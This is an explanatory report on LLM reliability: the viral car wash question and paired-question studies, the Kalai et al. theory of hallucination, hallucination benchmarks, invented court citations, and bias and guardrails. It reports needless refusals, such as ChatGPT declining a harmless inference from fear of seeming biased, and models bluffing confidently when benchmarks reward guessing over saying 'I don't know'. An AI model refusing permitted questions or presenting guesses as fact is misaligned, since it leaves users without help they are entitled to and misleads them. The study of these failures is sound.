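In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

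Like many entries in the collection, the car wash question was a stranger's odd question that spread on social media, but this time someone quickly measured how often models got it wrong. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, made each model choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 of the 53 models correctly chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and the other 15 varied. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

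A polling company put the same choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. That is lower than Wunderlich expected, and it suggests that the question is somewhat tricky for people too. The result isn't quite comparable with GPT-5's seven out of ten, because it is the share of people who answered correctly once, perhaps while hurrying through a survey, whereas GPT-5's score describes how consistent one system is.

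Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, correctly recommended driving on the single run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It made the same argument in the ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

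Some people blamed the wording for leaving out necessary information. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge* quoted one such complaint, and two IBM researchers partly defended the models. Chris Hay said that the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" mode switched off. Marina Danilevsky said that guessing what a user wants is difficult, and that a chatbot that always asked for clarification would drive people crazy. She added that the example had spread so widely that models had since learned it.

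*The Carwash Test*, an anonymous paper that repeated a similar question across dozens of chatbot configurations between March and May 2026, answers the objection that the puzzle is too trivial to matter. It argues that the test measures whether a model keeps track of a question's purpose when the surrounding words suggest another answer, which is narrower than general ability. That seems a fair reply. The complaint about missing information is also weak, because most people answered correctly without it.

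The text around the question also matters a great deal. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* had found that careful instructions helped. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt based on STAR, an interview technique (situation, task, action, result). With that prompt alone, the model was right in all 100 trials. When the same instructions were part of longer prompts from a working product, it was right in none of 20 trials with one and six of 20 with another. In four of those six, it never mentioned that the car had to be there.

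### Testing with pairs of questions

A right answer may therefore be weak evidence that a model has taken the situation into account. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, dealt with this by asking questions in pairs. Someone who wants to wash a car at the car wash should drive, but someone who only wants to buy a gift card there can walk. A model that always answers "drive" gets the first question right and the second wrong. The grape juice example from 2020 provided the same check.

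The team first varied the distance. For a trip to a coffee shop, the preference for walking should fall as the distance grows. Distance shouldn't matter for a car wash, because the car has to be there. Yet in all seven open models they examined, the preference for walking to the car wash fell with distance much as it did for coffee, though it was lower throughout. Six models favoured walking to the car wash at short range and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly favoured driving even at short range, but largely because it was less inclined to recommend walking anywhere. It had only a weak preference for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

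The team then drafted 141 pairs on other everyday subjects and kept 100 on which human raters clearly agreed, which largely answers the complaint about wording. In each pair, a very small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", removes a hidden obstacle and reverses the right answer. A model's score is p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is how often it makes the cautious choice with the obstacle and p₂ is how often it does so without it. A perfect model scores 1, and a model whose choices don't depend on the obstacle scores 0, however cautious it is.

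| | Cautious choice, obstacle present | Cautious choice, obstacle removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

These scores are much too high for models that only react to surface cues, since changing one word usually changed the answer. Most are also below the human score, which is a little inflated because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep. The ten models did worst when an object had to be at the destination. When a user asked about walking across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Telling four models to think step by step made almost no difference to their scores.

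Models did much worse in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 of them on 1,145 requests for impossible things, such as preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. The requests included numbers that a model could use to calculate a plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to make a plan in 54.8% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest score in the other study, did so in 14.4%.

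The researchers rewrote their questions until a strong model failed them, so the figures don't show how often such failures happen in normal use. Asking for a plan may also be a harder test than offering two choices, because a plan gives a model more chances to go along with a bad request.

Wu and colleagues also asked models about the underlying facts without requesting a plan, and the models often answered correctly. Some models mentioned the problem in their plans and carried on regardless. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this in 86.2% of the cases in which it recognized the trap. So these models often had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it, much as ChatGPT had with the joke about groceries. This counts against the strong claim that LLMs have no knowledge of how the world works. It fits a more modest version of Marcus and Davis's diagnosis, that models don't reliably apply what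 they know to a particular situation.

Simple changes to the prompt greatly reduced the failures in this study. But every question was a trap, so a prompt that made a model treat all questions as traps would also have seemed to work. Li and colleagues found this problem when they tested a prompt on paired questions, one with an obstacle and one without. The prompt told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing. This barely changed its answers when there was an obstacle, but made them cautious far more often when there was none.

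Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which are much newer than most of the models tested. There don't seem to be published car wash results for either model.

### Marcus's later verdicts

In *ChatGPT in Shambles*, published early in 2025, Marcus described asking the free version of ChatGPT for a table of US states and getting one that left out more than half of them. A later version of the table omitted Alaska. ChatGPT also miscounted the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces and treated "h" as a vowel. Marcus concluded that ChatGPT was "pretty much the same mix of brilliance and stupidity" as two years before. The errors were real and easy to see, but they came from one short conversation with the free version, when OpenAI was already selling reasoning models. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, Marcus called the model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

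By 13 November 2026, Marcus's position on reliability had softened slightly. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still held that LLMs were unreliable, and cited studies in which companies had gained little from using them. But he allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving", and objected that they might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars being spent. That objection is about investment, and a model could become far more reliable without settling whether the spending was justified. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) had called for a public boycott that September over the technology's dangers, though he said he did not "worry too much about extinction".

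Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, provided better evidence on reliability that autumn by testing models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about two thirds of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covered November tests of their successors and four other models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task.

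Marcus can fairly cite this result, since work that is 82% right may still need a person to find and fix the rest. But the complaint is very different from those in the 2023 collection, because Epoch was judging whole pieces of professional work by its own standards. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so letting them check themselves is risky.

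## Invented facts, biased answers and refusals

Many of the collection's early entries involve invented facts. In one, from a tweet by Cristian Georgescu, ChatGPT named four female US presidents, although the country had never had one. In another, the OpenAI model Davinci-3 gave John Warner seven references with oddly similar titles, none of which existed. When asked for a known poem, ChatGPT got the first six lines right and made up the rest.

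ChatGPT made up details about living people too. It described Mark Achbar, a 67-year-old producer and tech entrepreneur from Ottawa, as a 35-year-old from Toronto who wrote scripts and spent time in coffee shops. After Achbar pointed it to a Wikipedia page, ChatGPT wrote a better biography but still wrongly credited Achbar with co-writing a book.

Max Little asked ChatGPT for a scientific explanation of why genes code for different types of stars, and it supplied one. Little found that it would also cite made-up papers in support. Another contributor noticed that ChatGPT disputed homeopathy when asked about it directly, but explained "water memory", an idea that homeopaths rely on, as if it were established science. Most writing that explains why something happens is about real phenomena, so a model trained on such writing may continue from a false premise as if it were true.

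The question about the gender of the first female US president contains its own answer, so it requires no knowledge of history. ChatGPT sometimes answered it correctly, but it also gave false answers and refusals. When Jake Foster retried one of Marcus's prompts, ChatGPT made up what Davis called an obvious historical untruth. In Marcus's own experiment it refused to draw the inference, which the entry attributes to an "excessive fear of seeming biased". The random choice of the first few tokens may explain much of this variation. A president's name is a plausible next step if a reply happens to open as a history lesson, and a refusal is plausible if it opens with a warning about stereotypes.

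### Why models invent facts

The most detailed explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team began with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text before developers turn it into a chatbot. They showed that the resulting "base model" should make errors even if every statement in its training text is true.

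Their argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. A language model can take this test by labelling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that

G ≥ 2M − V/E − δ

where G is how often the model generates a falsehood, M is how often it mislabels a statement on the test, and V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a measure of poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often such statements really occur. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

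Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. It is right about the 364 wrong dates and wrong about the correct one. Since true statements make up half the test, M is 0.5. With δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random has about the same error rate, since it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

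Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to have seen each one to know it. Einstein's appears in many places, but a less famous person's may appear only in one obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many facts appear only once, there are probably many similar facts that don't appear at all, and the model can only guess at those.

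This explains Achbar's biography better than Warner's references. In the version of the work published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede that books and articles usually appear many times, on web pages and in other people's references. They suggest that a neural network is simply a less reliable store of titles than a database. The four imaginary presidents don't fit the theory well either, since few lists appear in print more often than the list of US presidents.

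Later training should remove such errors, and it does remove some. Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks used to compare models work against this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On those, even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

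They proposed deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is 60% sure of its answer has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say "I don't know". At 80% the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so it should answer. The break-even point is 75%. With a penalty of t/(1 − t), a model should answer only when its confidence is above t.

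Changing the incentives seems to change the behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### Whether invention is inevitable

For base models, Kalai and colleagues come close to agreeing with Marcus and Davis that errors are inevitable. Two of them, Kalai and Vempala, had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a well-calibrated model has to invent some facts of the kind that its training text can't settle. Unlike Marcus and Davis, Kalai and colleagues don't blame word-by-word prediction. Their 2025 proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it works word by word,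 and they point out that people also speak one word at a time.

A finished chatbot is different because it can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses only a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, therefore states that hallucinations are not inevitable. This is correct in principle, but hardly anyone would want to use that program. Building a model that attempts almost any question and still recognises when it doesn't know the answer is much harder.

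*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that grading rewards bluffing, but disputes that abstaining solves the problem, because it holds that fundamental limits guarantee some hallucination anyway. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a limit on what a model can know leads to false statements only if the model still answers or can't detect that it lacks the answer.

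*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala has no standard of truth beyond the source of the training text. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper mostly avoids this weakness by dividing statements into valid ones and errors from the start.

It is therefore fair to call invented facts inevitable in a base model. But OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further, and could have used that training to make it say "I don't know" more often.

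### How often models invent facts

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, some of them obscure, such as the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI quotes SimpleQA results for two small models from its GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

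For the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues tested four larger models, first without and then with a simple remedy. The remedy had each model answer a question twice, check whether its answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
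| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Most of these percentages come from subtracting published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point or so. All six models could decline to answer. OpenAI doesn't say whether its two could search the web, and it is unclear whether the default settings of the other four allowed it. Search was probably off, because a model that could look up the answers should have done much better. All six are older than the leading models of late 2026, and they probably make errors more often on obscure questions than in everyday use.

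The remedy removed many more wrong answers than right ones. But it lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 29% more of the questions, and would have answered roughly a third of those correctly.

In another part of the experiment, the models were given the penalty for a wrong answer. When it was 3 points, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered far too often.

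According to the website Live in the Future, a newer model, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rate appears to be the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-5.5 didn't get right, which works out at about 37% of the whole test. Its accuracy was the highest any model had achieved on the test, but when it didn't answer correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Again, it is unclear whether it could search.

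Web search and other kinds of retrieval let a model look up facts it would otherwise have to guess, but it may still report them incorrectly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes a similar problem at Perplexity, whose search engine adds citations to its answers. An audit of 1,826 of those citations, with search on, found that 34.7% led to pages that would not open or contained none of the figures cited. A claim can be true even if its citation is useless, so this figure doesn't measure how often Perplexity's statements were false. It is also unclear how free the legal tools and Perplexity were to decline to answer.

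### Invented court cases

Five months after the collection opened, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 in a case involving references invented by ChatGPT. The lawyers had used it for research in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case against an airline, and filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Castel fined them mainly because they stood by the fake decisions instead of promptly correcting the record.

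Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

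New cases became less frequent during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, with more than five weeks left. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

The fall is more impressive because use of AI has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But most of the cases involve people representing themselves, not law firms. Better models may also explain only part of the fall, because years of embarrassing headlines have given lawyers a strong reason to check their citations. Courts can also count only the fabrications that somebody notices.

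### Bias and guardrails

The collection's four early entries on bias include the Midjourney picture of white schoolboys and Ken McNamara's complaint that ChatGPT had defended efforts to remove bias from training data. The best-known example came from Steven Piantadosi, who on 4 December 2022 tweeted an exchange in which ChatGPT judged who would be a good scientist by race and gender, and favoured white men. His thread had many similar examples.

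OpenAI quickly released a patch. By the time of the post, ChatGPT answered the same prompt by stating emphatically that race and gender should not be used to judge scientists. Marcus and Davis credited public reports with forcing the change, but described the new reply as largely canned. In the caption reprinted by Communications of the ACM, the problem is described as only "partly addressed".

Marcus and Davis judged the guardrails too loose in some ways and too strict in others. Users could get around them by phrasing a request indirectly. The remaining bias entry is a ShareGPT conversation in which ChatGPT generally agreed to write ethnic jokes but sometimes refused. ChatGPT could also refuse to say that the first female president would be a woman. A guardrail that responds to the wording of a request will tend to miss harmful requests that avoid the usual words and block harmless ones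 that contain them.

The tweet and the patch are evidence that public reports could get a particular answer changed within weeks, but they provide no baseline for judging whether biased answers or needless refusals have become rarer. A test of bias would have to vary only the person's race or gender in otherwise identical prompts and count how often the answer changed. A test of needless refusal would need harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Developers have to run both, because a model that refused every question would pass the first test and a model with no guardrails would pass the second.
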